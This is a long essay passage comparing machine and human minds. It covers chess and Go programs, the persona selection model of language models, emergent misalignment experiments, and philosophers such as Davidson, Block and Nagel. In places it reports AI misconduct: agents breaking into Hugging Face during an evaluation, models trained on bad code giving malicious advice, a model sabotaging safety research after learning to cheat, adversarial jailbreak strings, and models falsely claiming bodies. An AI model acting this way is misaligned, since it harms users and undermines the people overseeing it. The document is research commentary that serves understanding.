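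Adding a little search to Maia made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Search is crucial to AlphaZero's strength, so in this case a technique that makes a program play well also makes it play less like a person. Together with the Go results, this shows that playing well and playing like a human are separate achievements. Which one a similar network achieved depended largely on its training data and whether it used search.

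Maia chooses human-like moves, but this is little evidence that it reaches them as a person would. It picks a move after a single pass through the network, without working through possible replies as people often do. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) likewise notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human decisions. Its biases are also only partly human. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia shares people's fondness for captures and checks but not their reluctance to move pieces backwards, at least when compared with Leela. Turing's deliberately wrong sum is a stronger example of the same difficulty, that human-like output is little evidence of a human-like procedure.

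### Grown more than designed

In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, applies a similar line of thought to the most capable current systems. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Engineers repeat a simple optimisation step many times, using enormous computing power, and this produces a complex system that works with abstract concepts and can simulate parts of human behaviour. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but they can't fully describe how it works as a whole. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, which is close to Sutton's reading of history.

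He concludes that this intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". A machine can surpass people at some things while remaining behind at others, which makes its overall capability hard to judge. He also concludes that a machine can be very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it still lags in others. If so, listing the human abilities that machines still lack, as sceptics often do, is a poor guide to their effects.

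Pachocki's second conclusion is that we can't assume machine intelligence follows human principles by default, or extends them to new situations as a person would, because it comes from a fundamentally different process. His example is an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. This shows that training can instil one restraint without the others that its designers intended. It is weaker evidence of an alien mind, since people also follow one rule to the letter while ignoring the purpose of others.

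A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), objects to the word "grown" because people choose the data, the measure of error and the optimisation method, and can switch the training off. It also accuses Pachocki of turning a gap in present knowledge into a claim that AI is unknowable in principle, but he doesn't go that far, and he hopes for better ways to monitor models. The point about choice is fair. Maia's makers, for example, got human-like moves by deciding to train it on human games. But such control has limits. AlphaGo Zero's designers wrote every term of its training formula and were still surprised that it learned ladders so late.

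### From games to general intelligence

AlphaGo Zero is limited evidence that intelligence can be built on other lines, because the rules of Go are fixed and fully known. Silver and colleagues gave the program the complete rules, the legal moves in every position, a way to score finished games, a network shaped to fit the grid of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. With perfect rules, a program can try out any sequence of moves and find out exactly what would happen. Someone deciding whether to change jobs has no such simulator and may never learn whether the decision was right. Silver and colleagues therefore say their method applies most directly to games in which both players can see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

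But the method needs a reliable way to check results. Mathematics and programming also provide one, which helps to explain why AI has advanced so quickly in both. The board games are a much weaker guide to tasks where people disagree about what counts as success. Even in Go, people have beaten very strong programs by exploiting mistakes that a good human player wouldn't make.

The other difficulty is that LLMs, unlike AlphaGo Zero, start by learning from human examples. In pre-training they predict what people wrote, much as Maia predicts what people play, so one would expect them to pick up many human habits. Their later reinforcement learning makes them more like the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then improved by playing itself. In its second game against Lee Sedol, which it won, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand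 times. So starting from human games doesn't keep a system within the range of human play once training rewards only winning. Pachocki has a related worry about values. He writes that a model may begin with generally good "thoughts" from its training text, but that enough training on very hard goals can teach it to bend them to suit the goal.

We need experiments to find out how far this has gone in any particular LLM, because we can't infer it from the system's origin. The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates evolved separately, yet both use a lens to focus an image on a light-sensitive surface, because that is a good way to see. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are a similar case. Sloman's niches suggest why this happens, since designs that must meet the same requirements may arrive at the same solution. Pachocki's argument establishes only that we cannot assume a likeness, though his title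 suggests more. Shared biology and upbringing give us some reason to expect another person to understand a rule roughly as we do. We have much less reason to expect this of a machine produced by a different process, so we have to test for it.

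## The view that language models imitate human characters

Pachocki expects machine intelligence to differ from ours because it comes from a different process. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, expect the same process to produce something more like us. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that an LLM learns from human writing to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This character can be human-like even if the network that produces it is as different from us as Pachocki thinks.

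### From predicting text to modelling people

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can predict a text better if it infers what sort of person wrote it and what the people in it believe. In one example, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong.

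Andreas also built a toy dataset of 10,000 short encyclopedia articles by three types of simulated author. Type A authors believed one set of propositions, type B authors believed a different set, and the third type believed everything in both, including the contradictions. No article identified its author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text and then had it write new articles. About a third of these fitted type A, a third fitted type B, and the rest fitted only the third type. The network could therefore write as an author with consistent beliefs, even though it had none as a whole. Andreas could also identify the author's type from the network's internal activity partway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When he set this activity to the average for type A, the network wrote like a type A author 89% of the time.

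Also in 2022, a writer known as janus proposed calling such a network a simulator and its characters simulacra. A reply to the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes janus as wanting a word for "something that roleplays minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explained the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot can play without picking an object, by giving answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the chatbot regenerate its reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. Shanahan and colleagues thought that a model similarly keeps many possible characters open, and that each line of dialogue rules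 some out. They also pointed out that a chatbot could stick to one object by writing it down in a hidden monologue, which a model with a chain of thought can now do.

### Selecting the Assistant

A pre-trained model can already serve as a crude assistant. A developer gives it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and it predicts what the assistant would write next. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training leaves this arrangement in place and changes what the network predicts about the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant's character, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

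P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

When training reinforces a reply to a prompt, characters who would probably have given that reply become more likely, and the others less likely. Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, so a conversation can still push the model towards a different one. For instance, a prompt with many examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests is strong evidence that this assistant obeys them.

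This is also why the view describes the character in human terms but not the network. Marks and colleagues give a story, partly written by a pre-trained Claude model, in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Saying that David is protecting his ambitions explains what he does, but it would make little sense to attribute those ambitions to the network, which could just as easily have written a generous David. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, compares describing characters in this way to discussing the psychology of Hamlet, who is also fictional.

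Unlike Hamlet, the Assistant can send emails and run programs. Shanahan and colleagues accepted that when role play has such effects, it matters much less whether the agent is acting for itself or only playing the part of an agent that does.

Marks and colleagues think human psychology helps predict what training will do. Suppose developers want a model to keep its instructions secret. They could reward it for replying that it has no instructions or for replying that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that rewarding it would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

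On this view, the character's motives, beliefs and manner are human-like. The network need not compute as a person would, just as a novelist can write a murderer without thinking like one.

### Bad code and bad character

An experiment by Betley and colleagues persuaded many people of this view. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

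In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They tested the copies on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. One copy trained to give wrong advice about cars, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not behave this way.

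According to the theory, someone who keeps giving harmful answers for no apparent reason is probably malicious, or at least sarcastic. Training a model on such answers makes it more likely to imitate characters of that sort, who also misbehave in other ways.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning in o3-mini, a model that writes a chain of thought. This is informative because the reward was a single number for each answer, which contained no information about how a malicious person talks. They suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. Some of the model's chains of thought mentioned a "bad boy persona".

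However, the effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive but not broadly malicious. Incorrect data written by people rather than by a model caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. But Anthropic reports that teaching Claude to cheat on programming tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.

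If the theory is right, the same bad code should do less damage when the user has asked for it, because supplying it on request doesn't suggest malice. Marks and colleagues report that it does, and compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a variant in which they left the insecure code unchanged but put an instruction before each training example, then removed the instruction for the test. An instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors was effective at preventing the broader malice, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors was not.

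But an innocent excuse can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also worked, and it gives no innocent reason for the bad code. Tan and colleagues propose that training changes a network less when the data are easier for it to predict, and that the instruction makes the bad code easier to predict. They found the same effect in a case unrelated to good or bad character. After they trained a model on answers in Spanish and capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it answered in English but often still used capitals.

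The two explanations are compatible. In the formula above, an instruction that makes every character equally likely to write bad code leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. But Tan and colleagues' explanation works without characters, so the success of these instructions supports the theory less than the spread of malice does. Tan and colleagues also admit they can't explain why, after this training, the instruction "You write insecure code" can still bring out the broad malice, although it was not used in training and doesn't call for malice.

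### Shared features and imagined bodies

If the Assistant comes from the characters learned in pre-training, the network should represent the Assistant and those characters in the same terms. Researchers can test this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's activity into many patterns, or features, only a few of which are active at once. They work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

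Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after the bad training. From about 2.1 million features they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, then narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the malicious copies behave better. Marks and colleagues note that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

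Researchers report that a feature for inner conflict in Claude is active both when Claude faces an ethical dilemma and when a character in a story does. A "panic" feature responds both to threats to shut Claude down and to descriptions of people panicking. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several models, the "Assistant Axis", that seems to encode being an AI assistant. It exists before post-training, when it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing a model's activity in the opposite direction seems to make it stop identifying itself as an assistant.

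Features that carry over from pre-training are the best evidence that language models imitate human characters, because this evidence doesn't depend on how human the output looks or how well the model performs. But these features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how common they are. A feature for panic may also represent the idea of panic, as a reader does when following a story, even if nothing in the network works the way panic does in a person.

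Models also describe themselves as having bodies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and miscopied numbers from the screen. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No developer would have trained a model to make such remarks, so they almost certainly come from human writing. But a system that only reused common phrases would also write "our ancestors", so these remarks are weaker evidence for a simulated person than the features are.

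The characters a language model can imitate also include machines. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Rogue machines often have this goal in writing about AI, and Claude's training is very unlikely to have rewarded it. An Assistant that draws on such stories would be imitating people's ideas about machines.

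### When the character makes no sense

Some of the mistakes language models make don't look like ones a person would make. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have ranked 9.11 above 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its chain of thought that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then said that it was correct after all and apologised. Zou and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, though it is hard to think of a character whom such a string would persuade.

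Marks and colleagues reply that in such cases the network is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. They imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong or not know the right figure. The line would count against the theory only if the author wrote it for some purpose unrelated to the character, such as sending readers a coded message.

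This reply is most convincing for the gibberish. Attackers choose the string so that the response will open with something like "Sure, here's", and a consistent character who had started that way would go on to help. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting the author drunk. For 3 + 5, they guess that the network has learned conflicting ideas about the Assistant, as someone who answers no to suspiciously easy questions and as someone who knows arithmetic, and can't combine them. The 9.11 case is harder to explain this way, because a network that can do advanced mathematics should be able to write a character who can compare two decimals.

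*R²A* (2026), a paper on making models adopt a persona suited to the task, distinguishes selecting a character from realising it. The probability of a response is calculated by multiplying the probability of selecting each character by the probability of the response given that character, then adding the results. According to the paper, selection and realisation need not be separate mechanisms inside the model. Someone who sees only a strange answer can't tell whether the fault lay in selection or realisation, and a defender of the theory that models imitate human characters can always blame realisation.

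Researchers can test this reply by giving the network the same task in other roles. A network that can't compare 9.11 with 9.9 should also fail when it plays a maths teacher or a bank clerk. If it succeeds in those roles, lack of ability doesn't explain the Assistant's mistake.

A commenter on the forum copy of the post *The persona selection model* objected that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so if training on it had left models harmless, the theory could also have explained that result. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looked egregious or malicious because the flaws appeared for no reason.

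The formula can express both arguments. Suppose that 1% of possible characters are malicious, 20% careless and 79% competent, and that they put a security flaw into a given answer 50%, 10% and 1% of the time, respectively. After one flawed answer, the character is most likely careless (61%, against 15% for malicious), but after two it is most likely malicious (55%). The theory's prediction therefore depends on numbers that neither side supplied, although any rise in malice over the original model would support the theory.

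The critic conceded that another result was harder to explain both ways. A model that had learned to use archaic bird names also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating that the United States had 38 states. Still, the critic was right that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence. The closest case to such a prediction is a finding by Tice and colleagues that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pre-training text leads to a better-behaved assistant. A co-author of the post says its first draft was complete before that paper came out.

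### Is anyone behind the mask?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction that has become a popular image for LLMs. It has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system or a set of physical laws. It runs the simulation, and only the characters have goals.

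Shanahan and colleagues took the second position about pre-trained models and wrote that it is "role-play all the way down". *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* similarly argues that a model can play a shoggoth as well as a friendly assistant, and questions why the shoggoth should be the real one. It suggests that there may be only a pile of masks.

Marks and colleagues describe a case between the two ends, in which a simple mechanism they call a router chooses which character to use. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user even though Bob sincerely doesn't know, and studying the characters'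 honesty would not reveal the deception.

Some evidence counts against a strong shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and filled in the rest. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly behave like pre-trained ones and show no sign of pursuing a goal.

An experiment with coin flips complicates this view. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem about dice if a coin lands heads, or to ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants with different tasks, and with the sides swapped, the model usually favoured the outcome that led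 to the task Claude prefers. The pre-trained version gave the two sides about equal chances.

The model was writing the user's words here, not the Assistant's, so something like a preference had spread beyond the character. A shoggoth with the same preferences would explain this, as would a network that has learned to tell stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants, or a network in which the Assistant's traits have spread to everything it writes. The experiment rules out the idea that post-trained models are pure predictors of text, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

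Similar leakage occurs when models play other characters. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds, had models play the characters, and compared each decision with what the model did without the character description. In three out of four choices, the model's default was something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. This shows that a model brings its own dispositions to a role. But those dispositions may simply be the Assistant's, in which case one character is playing another and there is still no shoggoth behind them.

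*On the functional self of LLMs* asks whether post-training creates a self beyond the characters a model plays, because a pre-trained model has no reason to identify with any of the people it predicts, while a post-trained one acquires beliefs about itself and comes to behave consistently. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly describes the Assistant as privileged among the model's personas. If this is right, "role play" describes today's assistants less well than the pre-trained models that Shanahan and colleagues mainly had in mind.

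### More reinforcement learning

AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can produce purposeful play with no human character to imitate. Marks and colleagues accept that it might do something similar in an LLM, but give two reasons to think it mostly hasn't. First, post-training may largely bring out abilities that a model already has. Second, a network that can already simulate people with goals can easily use that ability to act like a helpful person, so training is likely to reuse it, much as evolution made wings and flippers from the same forelimb bones.

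Evidence on the first reason is mixed. LLMs struggle to learn codes that are rare in their pre-training data, but small models seem to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. On the second reason, Marks and colleagues think that characters might become less useful if developers train AI for work that is very unlike anything people do, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues wrote that the theory had not seemed to predict behaviour any worse over that year, though they had not measured this.

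In the discussion of *the persona selection model*, another commenter argued that heavy reinforcement learning would break down the distinction between the Assistant and the network. Training would gradually distort the Assistant rather than produce a second agent, for example by changing what counts as honest so that honesty gets in the way less often. One of the authors suggested that the result might be related to the original character as a mammal's forelimb is to its distant ancestor's, while no longer resembling anyone in the pre-training text.

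If training did more than select and refine a character, a system could stop being human-like and still talk in the same friendly way. Its internal features would be better evidence of the change than its conversation. Minder and colleagues found in one comparison that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. A much larger share in models with far more reinforcement learning would suggest that this change had happened.

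## The view that a mind too unlike ours would not be a mind

The image of the shoggoth assumes that something could have thoughts and goals of its own and still be utterly alien to us. Some philosophers doubt that this makes sense. They hold that calling something a mind means we could understand it as believing, wanting and reasoning, so likeness to us is part of the word's meaning. Dreyfus's prediction about machines without bodies would be false if somebody built one that coped with everyday life. No machine could refute these philosophers' claim, because they wouldn't count a machine too unlike us as a mind, so the claim depends entirely on the arguments for it.

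### Making sense of a stranger

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who was writing about language, not machines. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he attacked the idea that different cultures or scientific eras might think in concepts that have no counterparts in one another. He argued that people share a conceptual scheme if their languages can be translated into each other, so people with a completely alien scheme would have to speak a language that nobody could translate into ours.

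A short argument against the possibility of an untranslatable language is that any evidence that we can't translate an activity is also evidence that it isn't language. Davidson accepted the conclusion but thought the argument came too close to settling the matter by decree. He therefore asked whether we could recognise a language in any other way, which would let us identify one we couldn't translate.

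Davidson considered two accounts of what a language is. The first is that a language organises the world, or our experience of it. A language has to pick things out to organise them, just as people organise a closet by arranging the things in it. If it picks out shoes and shirts, or stubbed toes and the sound of an oboe, we can start translating. The second is that a language is a set of sentences that fit the evidence. Davidson argued that sentences that fit all possible evidence are simply true, so an alien scheme would be one that was largely true but untranslatable.

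He doubted that we understand truth well enough, apart from translation, to make sense of this. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed that an acceptable theory of truth for a language must yield a statement of this form for each of its sentences:

"s" is true if and only if p

For the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß", p is "snow is white". For any foreign language, p is a translation, so this account of truth is no help with a language that we can't translate at all.

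The rest of the argument concerns languages that we can translate in part. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place. Your companion may have mistaken the boat, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If they had a good view, the second explanation is more likely. The sentences a person accepts depend on both what they believe and what their words mean, and an interpreter who knows neither can't work out one from the other. The interpreter can start only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, as the interpreter sees them. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought it was "not an option" but a condition of understanding anyone, because we can identify a mistake only against a background of agreement.

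The same method works on a language model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The model may be wrong about decimals, or it may be ordering the numbers as software versions, in which 9.11 does come after 9.9. An interpreter could ask it to subtract 9.9 from 9.11. If it answers −0.79, it is treating the numbers as decimals and the ranking was probably a mistake.

Davidson concluded that an interpreter could never have good reason to think that a speaker's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike the interpreter's own. He also thought it very unlikely that we could credit a speaker with complicated beliefs without translating their words. Together, these points suggest that nobody could have grounds for saying an uninterpretable machine was thinking. But the argument is about what a mind believes and says, not how it works. Davidson's interpreter compares a speaker's sentences with the circumstances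 in which they are spoken, and never looks inside the speaker. A machine could therefore be interpretable even if it used procedures that no human uses, as long as its beliefs made sense to us.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, required less of a mind. He described the "intentional stance" as interpreting an entity's behaviour "as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Shanahan, 2024, *Simulacra as conscious exotica*). We work out what the entity ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves from its circuits or code, but it is far easier to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, across a wide range of cases,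 really does have beliefs.

Dennett's version of the view is milder because it doesn't require a mind to have a language or to agree broadly with us. A dog qualifies, and AlphaGo Zero arguably does within Go. It still requires a mind to be rational, as ours are. If we couldn't predict something's behaviour by attributing any set of beliefs and wants to it, Dennett would see no reason to say that it had any.

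Saying that a machine "thinks" something implies more in some cases than in others. Shanahan points out that someone who says a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold doesn't expect to discuss the weather with it, but someone who says ChatGPT "thinks" Carlos Alcaraz is the Wimbledon champion does expect to be able to talk to it about tennis. He is still wary of saying that a simple chatbot has beliefs, because it can't check its words against the world and correct them. He thinks the description can be taken more literally as developers add tools that let a system do this. Many of today's systems can, for instance by running a program they have written and fixing it when it fails.

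### What an interpreter could miss

Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson's argument confuses what exists with what we can recognise. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagined people whose mental age never goes beyond nine. They could not understand relativity or advanced mathematics, and a philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument would wrongly conclude that nobody had concepts beyond their group's reach. Nagel saw no reason why there couldn't be beings with concepts beyond our reach in the same way. Thomas's *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos* describes Nagel's objection as a complaint against cutting reality "down to our size".

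*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* defends Davidson. A child may know every word in a sentence and still not grasp the truth it expresses. Similarly, our language might be able to express every truth, even though some are too hard for us to grasp. Davidson could then keep his link between truth and translation without limiting reality to what we can conceive. However, this defence weakens his argument as a test for minds. If our language can express some thoughts that are too hard for any human to follow, interpreters could fail even when there was something to interpret.

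Nagel's objection shows that a failure to interpret something doesn't prove it has no mind. But the objection gives us no reason to think that any particular uninterpretable thing has one, since we can't interpret the turbulence in a river either. We would need some other sign, such as the thing repeatedly reaching the same result by different routes when someone puts obstacles in its way.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever question Davidson's view by asking what makes a machine's words or internal states mean anything. According to externalist theories, meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. On Saul Kripke's account, for example, a name refers to a person because somebody once gave it to that person and others picked it up from there. Cappelen and Dever argue that such theories are modelled too closely on humans. They apply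 a version of Kripke's account to SmartCredit, an imagined program that labels some loan applicants "high risk". The program has never named anything as a parent names a child, but its causal history may still tie the label to a property of applicants. Its output could then be about risk even if nothing inside it resembles a banker's idea of risk.

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) go further. They suggest that AI systems may have contents that no human thought has, and that what fixes those contents may be quite different from what fixes human meanings. (Metasemantics is the study of what makes things mean what they do.) For example, a network might sort Go positions into groups that help it win but match no idea any player has had. Davidson could accept an isolated case like this, because we could describe the groups by listing positions, which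 we already understand. A system whose contents were nearly all like this would be a harder case. Cappelen and Dever present their proposal as exploratory and mainly want to persuade readers that alien content is possible. Showing that a particular machine had it would require a way to tell alien content from no content, which is the problem Davidson raised.

### The machine with every answer written down

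Davidson and Dennett both judge a mind from the outside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to show that this could never be enough. He imagined programmers with unlimited time and money who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps basing those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

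The machine would do well in any hour-long version of Turing's game, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared the machine to a man called Jones, who seems brilliant when he plays two chess grandmasters at once, until we find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. On that estimate, an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. Even six sentences could go in 10⁹⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that his target was a claim about what "intelligence" means, which a merely conceivable machine can refute. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no memorising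 machine could pass a Turing test. The two positions can be reconciled. Block is right that good conversation is not the same thing as intelligence, but in a universe of this size it can still be good evidence that a machine is doing something cleverer than lookup.

LLMs are far too small to contain such a table, so they must work out most of their replies by some method that needs less storage. This doesn't show that the method is good enough for intelligence. Block said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he couldn't say exactly what that richness was. He also held that the more a performance echoes someone else's intelligence, the more it misleads us. An LLM that repeats a famous proof is doing something like what Jones did, but one that proves an open conjecture cannot just be repeating someone's proof.

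Block rejected the conclusion that machines must think as we do, though his argument might seem to support it. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work differently from ours. We might draw inferences directly from sentences, while they first translate the sentences into a logical notation. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide for that reason that the Martians were not intelligent. In his view, intelligence does not require any particular kind of inner process, although some kinds rule it out.

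### Too few minds or too many

Block described two opposite mistakes a judge could make in Turing's game. A chauvinist judge rejects an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, while a liberal judge accepts a mindless one. The liberal mistake is easy to make, and people made it with a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. The program searched for key words, so if a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody," it might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

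If pain is a particular kind of activity in human neurons, then an octopus, whose nervous system is very different, can't feel pain. Functionalism avoids this conclusion by defining a mental state by what it does. Suppose a drinks machine charges ten cents and takes only five-cent coins. In state 1, a coin moves it to state 2. In state 2, a coin makes it release a drink and return to state 1. These rules fully define state 2, which could consist of a lever or an electric charge. Functionalists similarly define pain as whatever state injury tends to cause and that, along with other states, tends to cause distress and attempts to protect the injured part. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes an early version, by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that defined mental states with a machine table, a vastly larger set of such rules.

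Functionalism risks being too liberal, attributing minds to things that have none. In Block's example, a crowd of tiny people operates a human-looking body, each doing the work of some part of the mind. The body has all the right causal patterns, but many people find it hard to believe that it has a mind beyond those of the crowd. Functionalists can insist that it does, or they can require more specific patterns, for example by describing inputs and outputs in terms of eyes and hands. But each such requirement excludes more creatures that are merely unlike us.

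Functionalism doesn't settle how much a machine mind could differ from a human one, because it doesn't specify how finely to describe the patterns that make something a mind. At a coarse level, a Martian and a person may both remember, plan and avoid injury. At a fine enough level, a schoolchild and a mental-abacus user have different states when they multiply 23 by 14. Nobody would say that one of them lacks a mind, so the patterns that matter must be coarser than that.

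### Consciousness in exotic minds

The disagreement is sharpest over consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a person and presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. In *What is it Like to be a Bat?*, Nagel chose bats because hardly anyone doubts that mammals have experience, whereas he thought people were less sure about wasps and flounders. Bats' senses are still very different from ours, and he concluded from their case that some facts about experience may be impossible to express in any human language.

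Shanahan rejects this conclusion, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that words get their meaning from public use, so a word for something purely private would have no use. On this account, what we can sensibly say about another creature's consciousness depends on how it behaves and how it physically works. People's view of octopuses changed in this way. Divers spent years in their company, and a scientific review led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch found with high confidence that octopuses met seven of its eight criteria for sentience, the capacity for feeling. Britain legally recognised them as sentient in 2022.

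For stranger cases, Shanahan asks whether we could arrange an encounter. Suppose explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat inside it follows the pattern of a computation that simulates a world of objects and an agent moving among them. Engineers then find a way to put a human-controlled object into that world, so that people can interact with the agent and decide over time whether to treat it as conscious. If its behaviour remained unintelligible whatever they tried, Shanahan holds that talk of consciousness would not apply to it, and that there would be no hidden fact we had failed to discover. He places such cases in a region of the space of possible minds that he calls the "void of inscrutability".

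This is close to Davidson's position, and it faces a version of Nagel's objection. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth assumes that there is a fact about whether something is conscious and that no social or linguistic consensus determines it. Most people probably share this assumption. If a community agreed to stop calling octopuses conscious, that would not stop octopuses from feeling pain. Shanahan can answer that such a community would be ignoring public evidence about octopuses, but he can't say this about the void, where no evidence points either way.

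Shanahan's approach also excludes simple chatbots, since nobody can share a world with them. They become candidates only if given a body, real or simulated. Even then, he warns that a robot run by a language model reverses the order seen in animals, which had bodies and needs long before any of them had language. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees and defends the possibility of "pure thinkers" that have never been able to sense anything.

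### What talk is worth as evidence

Unlike animals, language models can write pages about their feelings. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, explains why this is weaker evidence of experience than it would be from a person. Viceroy butterflies have wings like those of monarchs, which predators avoid because monarchs are toxic. Once we know that the resemblance exists because of its effect on predators, we can't infer from the wings that a viceroy is toxic. It may be, but we would have to test it. Language models learn to produce text that people will read as meaningful, so we can't infer from the text alone that they have experiences.

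Birch calls a related difficulty the gaming problem. The behaviours that researchers use as signs of sentience in animals appear throughout human writing, so a model trained on that writing can reproduce them whether or not it feels anything. Adding more signs to the list would not help if the training text also contained the added signs. The persona selection model leads to the same caution, because a good simulation of a human character would include the character's remarks about pain.

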